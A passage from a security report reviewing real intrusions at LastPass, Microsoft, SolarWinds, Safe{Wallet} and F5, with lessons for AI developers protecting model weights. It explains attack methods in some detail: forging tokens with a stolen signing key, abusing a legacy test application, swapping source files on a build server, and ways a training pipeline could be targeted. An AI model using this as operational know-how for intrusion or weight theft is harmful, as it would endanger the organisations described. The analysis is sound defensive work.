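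Amazon confirmed on December 15 that the intruder had copied the customer database, and Toubba told customers a week later. GoTo, which shared the cloud storage, disclosed the theft of encrypted backups and an encryption key in January 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *LastPass cyberattack timeline*.

### What the stolen vaults led to

The thieves had copies of the vaults but not the master passwords. Because the files were on their own computers, they could guess passwords for as long as they liked without being locked out. Toubba said in his December 2022 notice that guessing would take millions of years for customers who followed the default settings, but conceded that weaker passwords could be guessed in far fewer attempts. Website addresses in the vaults were not encrypted, so a thief could have seen which customers used cryptocurrency exchanges and worked on those vaults first.

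In September 2023, KrebsOnSecurity (2023) published findings by the researchers Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan that thieves were opening the vaults and stealing cryptocurrency. The dozens of victims they had worked with had all stored a seed phrase, the secret that gives control of a cryptocurrency wallet, in their LastPass notes before the breach. None showed signs of the email or phone takeovers that usually come before such thefts. Many had fairly simple master passwords and old accounts that LastPass had never moved to its stronger settings.

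American authorities reached a similar conclusion. In a court filing described by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a Secret Service agent wrote that investigators had probable cause to link a $150 million theft in January 2024 to the people who attacked an online password manager. The government had recovered about $24 million. The filing did not name the victim, but the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT identified him as Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple.

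TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* reports tracing more than $35 million in stolen funds, with thefts continuing into late 2025. The firm, which sells cryptocurrency tracing tools, found links between the laundering and Russian criminals but could not confirm who had broken into LastPass. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* cites ZachXBT's figure of $12.38 million for thefts from LastPass users on two days in December 2024. TRM's total covers the same period, so the two figures probably overlap.

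Cracked vaults probably led to at least some of these thefts, but the total is much less certain. LastPass says it has seen no conclusive evidence that connects any of them to its breach. It has a point, because seizing money requires only probable cause, which is well short of the proof needed for a criminal conviction. LastPass also had tens of millions of users, so many victims of cryptocurrency theft would have been customers by chance alone. But chance doesn't easily explain why all the victims in Bax and Monahan's group had stored their seed phrases in LastPass, or why the thieves cashed out in such similar ways.

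The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the vaults' contents in unencrypted form, and found no material harm to British customers. Largely for that reason, it rated the failings as low in seriousness and fined LastPass £1,228,283, less than half the £2.7 million it had first proposed. *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (Bloomberg Government, December 2025) reported that the company would pay at least $8.2 million to settle an American lawsuit, plus up to $16.25 million for cryptocurrency losses. LastPass denied wrongdoing.

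The ICO fined LastPass for letting staff open work vaults on personal devices and link those vaults to their personal accounts. It did not penalise LastPass for the code theft, which had exposed no customer data.

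## Microsoft, 2021–2024: keys and passwords found in ordinary corporate systems

Microsoft left a key in use for seven years, and in 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used it to read the email of senior American officials. It was far more powerful than the stolen key that LastPass left in use for several weeks, which let an intruder decrypt the backups that held customers' vaults, but not the passwords inside them. Later in 2023, a different group guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account and went on to read the email of the company's executives. The American and British governments identify this group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

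The fullest account of the Chinese operation is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the Board in 2022 to investigate major hacks, with members from government and the security industry. Because Microsoft cooperated fully, much of the Board's information about Microsoft's systems comes from the company itself.

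### A signing key from 2016

When someone logs in to an online service, an identity system usually issues a token, a piece of data that other systems accept as proof of who the user is. The identity system signs each token with a signing key, and the other systems check the signature. Anyone with a copy of the key can make tokens for any user it covers without knowing their password.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for its consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and meant to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced its consumer keys by hand and infrequently, and it stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to this process. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old, so the 2016 key still worked in May 2023, when the group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 was using it to forge tokens.

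The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but a mistake by Microsoft's developers let it open those of companies and governments too. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the developers had wrongly assumed a shared piece of software checked which kind of key had signed a token. With the key and this error, the hackers could read essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

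The hackers used their access sparingly, which Microsoft thought was partly to avoid detection. The Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims, who included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department detected the hackers in June 2023 because it paid for a premium log of access to its mailboxes and its analysts had written their own rule to flag unusual access. Few if any of the other victims had bought the log. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion, and for the first ten days of its investigation it assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised devices in the usual way.

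When Microsoft disabled the key in late June, it almost immediately saw Storm-0558 trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, or tricking people into giving up their logins. This is unusually direct evidence of how much work the stolen key had saved the attackers. It had let them open a mailbox without involving its owner, whereas phishing meant fooling people individually, any of whom might have reported them.

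### The engineer who came with an acquisition

Between April and August 2021, Storm-0558 had access to Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account. The engineer had joined Microsoft when it bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company, in April 2020. Microsoft believes the group targeted the engineer for their 5G expertise and compromised their device before the acquisition. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials to use on that device, and the group captured a token and logged in as the engineer.

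If Microsoft is right about the order of events, the hackers may not have been after Microsoft when they compromised the device. Their access to a small telecoms company became a way into Microsoft when Microsoft bought the company. AI developers also buy smaller firms, and could acquire compromised devices with them. The Board recommended that large companies check new acquisitions for intruders, and warned that attackers may target a firm after its sale is announced but before it is completed.

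Once inside Microsoft, the group read documents on an internal file-sharing system. Microsoft concluded that the group was looking for information about how the company managed its cloud service and verified identities, and believes the group obtained sensitive authentication data.

Storm-0558 had long been interested in login systems and keys. Google has linked at least one entity tied to the group to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Those hackers wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers had worked on it, and where the companies managed their keys. Security researchers also connect Storm-0558 with the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA, whose login devices tens of millions of people used.

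### The crash dump that nobody found

In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation that connected the two intrusions. According to Microsoft, the system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. The dump should have excluded the signing key, but a software fault left it in. Staff who didn't know this moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network, which the compromised engineer's account could reach. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this "the most probable mechanism".

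Soon after publishing its explanation of how the key was stolen, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the public explanation until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. If that explanation were true, the theft would be an excellent example of early access, because an intruder would have taken a key from an unimportant part of the network and used it two years later in a major espionage operation.

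In its correction, Microsoft still called theft through the engineer's account its "leading hypothesis". The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Nine months after the discovery, the company was still working through 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key as Microsoft was creating it and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. *Securing our future* (2025), a Microsoft progress report on its security reforms, still described only how the company suspected the hackers had obtained the key.

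The link between the 2021 intrusion and the 2023 email thefts is unproven. Microsoft believes in it mainly because it knows of no other time Storm-0558 got into its network. This is weak evidence because a company that did not notice the loss of such an important key could easily have missed another intrusion. The group's search for identity information in 2021 is better evidence, but hackers linked to the group had been searching for the same things since 2009, so the search doesn't point to any particular break-in.

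The spies also appear to have waited nearly two years to use the key, which is odd given its value. But Microsoft based its published start date in May 2023 on logs it kept for only 30 days, and the Board heard that the thefts could have begun earlier. The key may also have been less useful in 2021. Microsoft says that its mail systems adopted the shared method of checking keys in 2022, and that the developers' mistake came with that change. A thief with the key in 2021 could have forged logins to consumer accounts, but probably not to the State Department's mail.

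If the hackers did take the key in 2021, it became much more valuable after the theft because of a change Microsoft made for unrelated reasons. The missed retirement date also matters more in that case. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, a month before the crash and the start of the intrusion. If it had done so, the hackers would probably have found a useless key.

### A test account that led to the executives' mail

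The second case began in late November 2023, less than three months after Microsoft published its crash-dump theory. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts until it got into one. That account belonged to an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that staff had set up for trials, and did not require a second proof of identity.

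Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asked how such an account could have access to executives' email. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the hackers used the account to reach an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, then used the application's permissions to give themselves access to mailboxes. Apparently nobody had noticed that the application could do this.

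The hackers read a very small percentage of the company's mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. At first they were looking for information about themselves. Microsoft detected them on January 12, 2024, and removed their access to the mailboxes on about January 13, so they had access for around seven weeks.

In its first public statement, on January 19, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached customers' systems, production systems, source code or AI systems. This may well have been accurate, because until then the company had found only the theft of email.

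### What the stolen mail opened

On March 8, Microsoft (2024) reported that in recent weeks the group had been using information from the stolen mail to gain, or try to gain, further access, and that it had got into some source code repositories and internal systems. In an amended filing with the US securities regulator, Microsoft said it had "determined" this. Microsoft had cut off the group's access to the mailboxes almost two months earlier, but the hackers could still search the mail they had already stolen.

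*Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (Bajak, 2024) reported that Russian state hackers had found passwords, certificates and authentication keys in messages between Microsoft and its customers. Microsoft said it was still trying to evict the hackers. It would not say which source code they had seen or what new abilities they had gained, so it is hard to judge how useful the stolen secrets were.

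Microsoft also said that some parts of the attack, such as password guessing, had increased as much as tenfold between January and February. The stolen mail might have helped the hackers choose which accounts to attack. But the increase could equally mean that the mail contained fewer working credentials than they wanted, since hackers with plenty of valid passwords have less need to guess. Microsoft was speculating when it suggested that the group might be using the mail to build up "a picture of areas to attack". Only the break-ins to repositories and internal systems prove that the group used what it stole.

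In its emergency directive *ED 24-02*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that the theft of agencies' correspondence with Microsoft posed a "grave and unacceptable risk". Agencies had to act immediately on any credential they knew or suspected the hackers had. By April 30, 2024, they also had to reset credentials in the associated applications, switch off applications they no longer used, and check account logs for misuse. Every affected agency also had to work out what its stolen emails contained. Much of this work was needed because people had sent passwords by email, perhaps years earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* lists the directive among those that CISA has since closed.

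The best-documented use of a stolen secret against a customer lasted one second. *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024) cites officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who said the hackers used one set of credentials from the stolen emails to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account. The officials thought the hackers were probably checking that the credentials worked, presumably with a larger break-in in mind.

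This happened around January, and the department learned of it in March, so for perhaps two months the hackers had a working login without the department knowing. The department changed the login details once it found out, and its review of the stolen emails found no other credentials. The US Agency for Global Media, which runs government-funded news services abroad, also said that the hackers might have taken some of its data. Gorrivan and colleagues asked other federal agencies as well. The Peace Corps said it had dealt with a weakness after a warning from Microsoft, and none of the others disclosed any effects.

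### Why old credentials are worth stealing

Companies can rotate only the credentials they know about. If an engineer sets up a test account, moves to another team and forgets it, the account keeps working because no one has a reason to turn it off. Staff may also be afraid to replace an old credential they do know about, in case an important system depends on it. Microsoft's outage shows that this fear is reasonable. As a result, the credentials a company understands least can last the longest, and an intruder who finds one doesn't have to hurry to use it.

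Old accounts also tend to have weaker protection because the company created them under older rules. Microsoft says that if the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would require a second proof of identity. The Russian group seems to have habitually looked for such accounts. NSA's *Russian Cyber Actors Target Cloud-Hosted Infrastructure* (2024) reports that the group gets into cloud systems primarily through inactive accounts and automated system accounts. Automated accounts belong to software, so no person can approve a login on their phone. MeriTalk quotes a government advisory warning that these accounts often have extensive privileges.

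Valid credentials also attract little notice, as the LastPass theft showed. Exchange Online accepted Storm-0558's tokens because the signature was genuine, and Microsoft had no database of issued tokens to check them against. After Operation Aurora, Google redesigned its identity system to record credentials as it issues them wherever possible, so that it can reject any it never issued.

An unused credential ought to be the easiest kind to monitor, because any use of it is suspicious, but its owner has to remember that it exists. After Microsoft disabled the 2016 key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every attempt to do so had to come from the hackers. The company used these attempts to trace their activity. It could have had a similar warning system years earlier if it had retired the key on time and set an alert for its use.

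Microsoft's later clean-up suggests that it had lost track of many tenants and applications. It had removed 6.3 million tenants by April 2025 and, according to *Securing our future* (2026), decommissioned 1.4 million unused applications by July 2026. Most of these were probably harmless, but Midnight Blizzard needed only one old application with too much access. Microsoft has also moved its signing keys into special hardware and now rotates them automatically.

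An AI developer has far fewer old accounts than Microsoft, but it may create many of its accounts while it is still small and does not expect foreign spies to target it. If it grows quickly, it may never go back and check them. A forgotten test account with access to a research cluster would be of little interest until the company started to train valuable models there.

Signing keys could be even more useful to an attacker willing to wait, because they can be used to forge logins for accounts created long after the theft, whereas a stolen password opens one existing account. An intruder who took a signing key from a young AI developer could impersonate whoever later had access to the weights, as long as the company's systems still trusted the key. The Board recommended rotating keys automatically and often, for example every month, which would reduce the useful life of a stolen key from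 years to weeks.

### Test systems and mail as a way in

An intruder cares about what a system connects to as well as the data it holds. Companies spend more on protecting systems that hold valuable data, and by that standard an old test account deserves very little protection. The test application was valuable because of its permissions, whatever data it held. If Microsoft's crash-dump theory had been correct, the debugging environment would have been another example. Engineers used it to find software faults, and nobody intended it to contain a key that could open mailboxes around the world.

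Mail, by contrast, does hold valuable information, though people rarely think of it as a store of passwords. Staff send each other credentials to get a job done, and the messages stay in the mailbox long after everyone has forgotten them. Mail also contains much of what a thief would want to know before attacking better-protected systems, such as who is responsible for what, which projects are behind schedule and which security problems remain unfixed.

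Midnight Blizzard first looked for what Microsoft knew about the group. An intruder who can read the security team's mail may learn that the team has noticed something, in time to change methods or go quiet. This could be as useful as a password to someone planning to steal weights, because they would have to stay undetected during the long time it takes to move the file.

The Russian hackers probably wanted the mail itself, since reading executives' correspondence is ordinary work for an intelligence service. The passwords may have been incidental. Spies who break into an AI developer for its unpublished research could likewise obtain credentials and decide later what to do with them.

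### The two cases as evidence

The Chinese hackers gained much more, but their case doesn't meet the test for proof that an early intrusion helped with a later theft. They had the key and used it, but nobody can show that they got it during the 2021 intrusion. Somebody almost certainly took the key before May 2023 without Microsoft noticing, because the alternatives, such as the use of a quantum computer, are exotic. So an earlier theft almost certainly made the later one possible, but it is unclear when and how that earlier theft happened.

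Microsoft also had a reason to prefer the 2021 explanation, because customers would be reassured by a theft that involved a compromised account it had already dealt with and a software fault it had already fixed. The Board pointed out that losing a signing key through unknown means is much worse, because the company can't tell whether it has closed the gap. It is also unresolved whether the hackers took other keys. In his written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised (Smith, 2024).

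The Russian case passes the test. One group stole the email, and Microsoft itself determined that the same group then used information from it to get into source code repositories and internal systems. The admission is credible because Microsoft had little to gain from making it, especially after its more reassuring statement in January. However, the known gains are an unspecified amount of source code, access to some unnamed internal systems, and one second of access to a test environment. The hackers may have gained much more that Microsoft has not disclosed or does not know about.

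The Russian group also used the stolen information within weeks or months, while the claim about AI developers concerns intruders who might wait for years. Only the Chinese case could be an example of a stolen credential being useful after that long, and Microsoft can't check whether it is, because it had already deleted the logs from 2021. The Board recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to signing keys for as long as each key is in use and at least two years after it expires. Without such logs, the longer a thief waits to use a stolen key, the less likely anyone will be able to prove where it came from.

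## SolarWinds, 2019–2020, and Safe{Wallet}, 2025: studying a build pipeline before altering it

Several years before Russia's SVR read the email of Microsoft's executives, it broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. The hackers hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, which SolarWinds then sent to its customers. Microsoft has said little about what the stolen email gave the SVR access to, but investigators recovered the malware that the SVR wrote for SolarWinds. It would have worked only for someone who already knew how the company built Orion.

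The hackers mainly wanted a way into SolarWinds' customers. Chesney (2021), in *SolarWinds and the Holiday Bear Campaign*, explains that customers ran Orion on their own networks and routinely accepted its updates. SolarWinds signed each update digitally so that customers could check that it came from the company. Anyone who could alter an update before SolarWinds signed it would get thousands of organisations, including parts of the US government, to install the altered version.

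### Nine months inside before a harmless test

In January 2021, SolarWinds published its first detailed timeline, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, which put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. Krebs on Security (2021) narrows this to September 4. An Orion release from October 2019 contained a small test change by the hackers. According to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike, who led the forensic work, traced this code back to September 12. It checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor and returned a zero or a one. The hackers apparently wanted to see whether they could get a change into a signed, published release without anyone noticing.

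SolarWinds corrected this timeline in May 2021. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says that the hackers had stolen credentials and had been studying the company's development environment, internal systems and email for at least nine months before the October test, which takes the intrusion back to January 2019 or earlier. The original dates would have meant that the hackers were ready to tamper with a major commercial product eight days after they arrived, and gained very little from early access. The company still didn't know how they got in, but thought they had probably used an unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed a password or tricked an employee.

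While they had access, the hackers created and moved files that SolarWinds believes contained source code for Orion and other products, although it could not recover the contents. They also read some employees' email.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave a more detailed account when it sued SolarWinds for misleading investors. The SEC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the hackers logged in remotely in January 2019 with stolen credentials, from a device that SolarWinds did not manage. A network engineer had warned about this weakness six months earlier. The hackers then moved between the corporate network and the development systems, looked for flaws in both, and collected more credentials. The complaint also alleges that they "used information gained from their access" to begin the test, which it dates to November 2019. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack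 began in 2019* reports that the test injections continued through November, so the dates may describe different stages of the same test.

The claim about early access depends on this link, but the SEC never had to prove it. The agency dropped the case in November 2025 on terms that prevent it from suing again over the same claims, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). The malware is better evidence of the link than the SEC's allegation.

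### What the hackers had to know about the build

To produce a release, an automated build server copies the source code from the company's repository and compiles it into a form that computers can run. The hackers put a hidden program on SolarWinds' build server. Just before the compiler read one source file, the program replaced it with a version containing the backdoor, and afterwards it put the original back. SolarWinds found that the hackers had never altered its repository.

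Swapping a source file carelessly would have exposed the hackers, because programmers investigate failed builds. The hackers had to know how the server built Orion, where it kept the code, and which file they could add to without disrupting the rest of the program. They also needed that file's exact current text, because programmers edit their code often, and replacing a new version with an old one could have stopped the build or removed a feature that somebody would miss.

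The SolarWinds hackers hid a program in the build system that swapped a source file for their own version. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, named after the program, reports that the program first checked whether the file matched the version the hackers expected, and left the build alone if it didn't. The hackers also suppressed any compiler warnings about their code, since a programmer could have seen them in the build log. They seem to have had a way to shut the program down without interrupting a swap.

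CrowdStrike concluded that the hackers understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote this program. They probably could not have written it otherwise. They could have decompiled part of a bought or stolen copy of Orion, but that would not have shown them how SolarWinds had arranged its build server or what the current source file looked like.

The SolarWinds case therefore passes the three-part test more clearly than OPM's does. The hackers entered before they could reach Orion's customers, learned specific facts about the build, and used those facts in their malware. However, the malware doesn't show that they needed nine months to learn them. They may have spent much of that time reading mail or working on other victims. They also had access to SolarWinds throughout, so they never had to rely on an old copy of anything. The check on the source file suggests they knew how quickly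 such a copy could go out of date.

### Why the signed update looked genuine

A valid signature also shows that nobody has changed an update since the company signed it, but not that the company signed what its programmers wrote. At SolarWinds, the SVR swapped the code before the company signed the updates, so the backdoored versions had valid signatures. The SVR therefore didn't need to steal a signing key, unlike the hackers who forged logins to Microsoft's email service.

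Checking the source code in the repository would not have helped either, because it was clean. Meyers compared the method to slipping a razor blade into a chocolate just before a machine seals the wrapper.

SolarWinds dates the real backdoor to February 20, 2020, about four months after the test release. Customers began to receive it in March, and up to about 18,000 downloaded an affected version. After installation the backdoor did nothing for around two weeks. It then contacted the hackers, disguising its messages as Orion's normal reports to SolarWinds, and the hackers decided which victims to pursue.

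The hackers pursued very few of the customers who received the update. In January 2021, CISA (2021) and other American agencies said they had identified fewer than ten government agencies where the hackers had gone further. SolarWinds later estimated that the hackers had broken into fewer than 100 customers. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told NPR the number was slightly higher, at about 100 companies and a dozen government agencies, including Microsoft, Intel and the Treasury. Some of the other customers had never installed the update, or had installed it on a server without internet access.

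Chesney writes that the hackers often removed the backdoor from networks that did not interest them. This counts against the simplest version of the claim about early access. The SVR had a potential way into thousands of organisations, some of which might have become valuable targets later, and it gave up many of these openings. Each extra backdoor raised the chance of discovery, and a single discovery could expose the whole operation. A small AI developer that installed the update in 2020 could easily have been among those the hackers dropped.

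In June 2020 the hackers also removed their malware from SolarWinds' build environment, but the SEC alleged that they kept logging in to the company's systems until about November. It also alleged that they copied around seven million emails from more than 70 employees, including members of the security team, between December 2019 and December 2020. If so, they removed the malware most likely to expose them and kept less noticeable access, which they could have used to learn whether anyone suspected a break-in.

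Several people came close to finding the backdoor. According to the SEC, a government agency told SolarWinds in June 2020 that the agency's copy of Orion was trying to contact unknown websites. In July, Steven Adair of the security firm Volexity traced suspicious activity at a client to what might have been a bad Orion update. He told NPR that he had too little evidence to report it. The security firm Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor about three months later and worked on it with SolarWinds, but neither company found the cause. By then the hackers had cleaned the build environment, and the backdoor remained only in the finished product.

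FireEye, also a security firm, eventually found the malicious code. Its staff had noticed that an employee seemed to have two phones registered on the company's network, and discovered that an intruder had added one of them. Their investigation led to Orion, which they took apart. FireEye told SolarWinds about the code on December 12, 2020. The hackers had been in SolarWinds' network for about 23 months.

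### Safe{Wallet}: from a laptop to $1.5 billion in 17 days

North Korean hackers needed much less time to turn a software company's product against one of its customers, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit kept some of its money in a cold wallet, which is designed to be harder to reach than the accounts an exchange uses every day. Several employees had to approve any transfer out of it, and Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that they did this through Safe{Wallet}, a service run by another company. Requiring several approvals protects against one dishonest or careless employee, but all the employees relied on the same web application to show them what they were approving.

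The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes the findings that Safe{Wallet} published after an investigation with Mandiant. On February 4, 2025, the hackers compromised the laptop of a developer who was one of the very few employees with high-level access. They probably persuaded the developer to download a project that looked like a stock-trading simulator.

According to the timeline in Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, the hackers entered Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account the next day, using login sessions the developer had already opened. They tried and failed to register their own device as a second proof of identity, which presumably left them dependent on the developer's sessions. They studied the account until about February 17 and changed a file on the company's website on February 19.

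The hackers matched their activity to the developer's working hours, as the LastPass intruder had imitated an engineer. But they connected through a commercial VPN, and their computer reported an operating system made for security testing. Both were unusual enough that a monitoring system could have flagged them, yet the hackers stayed in the account for more than two weeks.

The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes the findings of Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft for Bybit. The altered code acted only on transfers from Bybit's wallet and one other address, so other customers would have noticed nothing. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that on February 21, Bybit's employees approved what looked like a routine transfer but was a request that gave the hackers control of the wallet. The hackers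 restored the clean file two minutes after the theft. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor.

The Safe{Wallet} theft left less evidence of what the hackers learned than the SolarWinds breach did. They deleted their malware and the laptop's command history, and heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that Safe{Wallet} expected its reconstruction to remain incomplete. The altered code shows that they knew which wallet belonged to Bybit and how the website prepared a transfer. They could have learned much of this from outside, because blockchains record transactions publicly and Safe{Wallet} publishes its code. After the theft, Khan (2025) analysed the company's release process in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* without breaking into its systems.

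The hackers may therefore have done part of their research before February 4, so their preparation may have taken longer than the two weeks they spent inside the cloud account. Inside the account, they could learn things no public repository would show, such as which files the developer's sessions allowed them to change.

### Why one took months and the other weeks

| | SolarWinds | Safe{Wallet} |
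|---|---|---|
| First known access | January 2019 | February 4, 2025 |
| Harmless test | Autumn 2019 | None known |
| Malicious change | February 20, 2020 | February 19, 2025 |
| Time from access to malicious change | About 13 months | 15 days |
| Time before the hackers removed it | About four months | Two days |
| How the attack came to light | A customer investigated its own break-in | The money had gone |

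The SVR was thirteen months slower partly because its change had to pass through more steps before taking effect, and probably not because its hackers were less skilled. At SolarWinds the change had to get through the compiler, the company's checks, the signing and the release, and then work on thousands of networks the hackers had never seen. Safe{Wallet}'s hackers apparently changed a finished file on a live website, so they did not have to tamper with a build, and the next person to open the page received the new version.

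The release schedule also slowed the SVR down. Products like Orion come out every few months, and the hackers had to wait for a release to learn whether their test had worked. They therefore spent at least some of the thirteen months waiting, and an intruder with the same knowledge could not have shortened that wait much.

The hackers also had different goals. The SVR wanted to read government mail for as long as possible, so a backdoor that anyone noticed in the first week would have been almost useless. The North Koreans needed their code to work only once, and to stay hidden only until the transfer went through, because Bybit was bound to notice that $1.5 billion was missing. It therefore made sense for them to take more risks.

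A thief who wants a single copy of a model's weights is closer to the North Koreans' position, because the developer can't take the copy back once it is out. A few weeks of study might be enough, but the thief would also have to stay hidden while transferring the file out. A state that wants each new model as the developer finishes it would have more reason to behave like the SVR.

Better controls might have slowed the North Koreans. Khan notes that Safe{Wallet} added signed records of its releases on February 26, five days after the theft. These records show which source code a release came from, but they would have exposed the altered file only if something had checked the live website against them. Khan thought the release process still had gaps.

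### How far a training pipeline resembles a build pipeline

Neither case involved AI, so any lesson for AI developers depends on how similar the systems are. The closest match is the automated build pipeline that usually packages an AI developer's training code from a repository and installs it on the cluster. An intruder who altered the code in that pipeline could run software on machines that hold the weights, while the repository looked clean. The intruder would also need the kind of knowledge that the SVR had, because a change that crashed or slowed a training run would attract engineers at least as quickly as a failed build of Orion, since an idle cluster is very expensive.

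Job scheduling is a looser match. A scheduler decides which tasks run on which machines and, like a build server, starts work by itself, often through automated accounts. An intruder who had watched one for months would know which tasks normally read the complete weights and what an ordinary failure looks like. But a build server does roughly the same thing every time, while researchers run varied experiments at all hours, so the intruder has less of a routine to learn, though more activity to hide in.

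The training pipeline also saves checkpoints, copies of the weights from which a run can restart after a fault. The storage that holds them resembles the cloud account that held Safe{Wallet}'s website in that automated processes use both and a few employees have powerful access. But a weight thief has to copy out a very large file, while Safe{Wallet}'s hackers only had to insert a small change.

The biggest difference between a build pipeline and a closed model's training pipeline is that a build pipeline exists to send software to other people. Both groups of hackers used that delivery system. A closed model's weights are supposed to stay inside the company, so its training pipeline has no delivery system for a thief to use.

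The SolarWinds hackers apparently took a lot of data over a long period. If the seven million emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, which is only a guess, they totalled about 700 gigabytes, a little under half the size of Kimi K3. The SEC alleged that the hackers took data without triggering the company's data-loss detection software. But SolarWinds kept its mail in Microsoft's cloud, where employees routinely download messages from many locations. Weights would be much harder to remove this way from a data centre that caps outgoing traffic.

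SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to study and alter all three in the same way. An AI developer could do this for the code it installs on its clusters, but not for the model itself, since few companies would pay for a major training run three times. Even if one did, small differences in how the machines carry out the calculations would usually produce different weights each time.

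Knowledge of a training pipeline probably also goes out of date sooner. SolarWinds said its build process was common throughout the software industry, and Meyers thought the hackers could have adapted their malware to many other products. AI developers write much more of their training software themselves and change it often as their clusters grow. This makes the system harder for an outsider to guess, so time inside is more valuable. But what an intruder learned while the company was training small models might no longer apply by the time it trained a valuable one.

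## F5, 2025: stolen source code, and how AI changes its value

Intruders at F5, a Seattle company that makes network equipment, were in much the same position as the SVR at SolarWinds. They spent a long time inside the development environment of a product that many large organisations trusted. F5 found no sign that they altered the product, but they copied some of its source code and F5's information on flaws it had not yet disclosed. The value of those copies depends increasingly on AI, because models can now search code for flaws.

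The product, BIG-IP, sits between the internet and an organisation's applications, directing traffic and controlling access. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* (2025), from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports more than 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP systems exposed to the internet. Government agencies and Fortune 500 companies rely on BIG-IP, so a flaw in it could let attackers into many other networks.

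### What the intruders copied

F5 learned of the intrusion on August 9, 2025, and announced it on October 15. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice to investors, says that a state-backed attacker had "long-term, persistent access" to the BIG-IP development environment and to the platform where engineers shared technical knowledge. F5 named no country, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the attack had been attributed to a China-based espionage group.

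Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up the product. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), by its security chief, Christopher Burger, says these were mainly internal notes on troubleshooting, new features and requests for bug fixes. Such notes would help a thief planning to attack one of those customers, and the customer could do nothing to protect the notes.

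The information about undisclosed flaws was the most immediately useful item, and it lost value fastest. F5 announced the intrusion 67 days after discovering it, and the US Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on September 12. During that time the intruders may have known of weaknesses that customers could not fix. F5 then released fixes for 44 flaws, including those in the stolen files, according to BeyondMachines (2025). After that, the information was useful only against organisations that had not updated. Customers downloaded the new versions 24,000 times in the first week.

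Before F5 expelled them, the intruders could presumably also read about new flaws as engineers recorded them. That made their ongoing access much more valuable than the copy they kept. But the information may have been less dangerous than it sounds. F5 said that some of the flaws were high-severity, but that it knew of no undisclosed ones that were critical or let an attacker run code remotely.

The outside firms NCC Group and IOActive supported F5's conclusion that nobody had changed its source code or its build and release pipelines. Checking the pipelines was important because, in the SolarWinds attack, the repository was clean while the build server was inserting a backdoor. The F5 intruders may not have had enough access to do the same, or they may have preferred a steady supply of flaws to an altered update that could have exposed them.

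### Has anyone used the stolen code?

A week after the announcement, Burger wrote that F5 had seen no exploitation of the stolen flaws and no sign of the files circulating publicly. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* reported that attackers were using a critical flaw in BIG-IP's access-control software to run their own code, and had begun before a fix existed. *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 15,000 deployments were potentially at risk.

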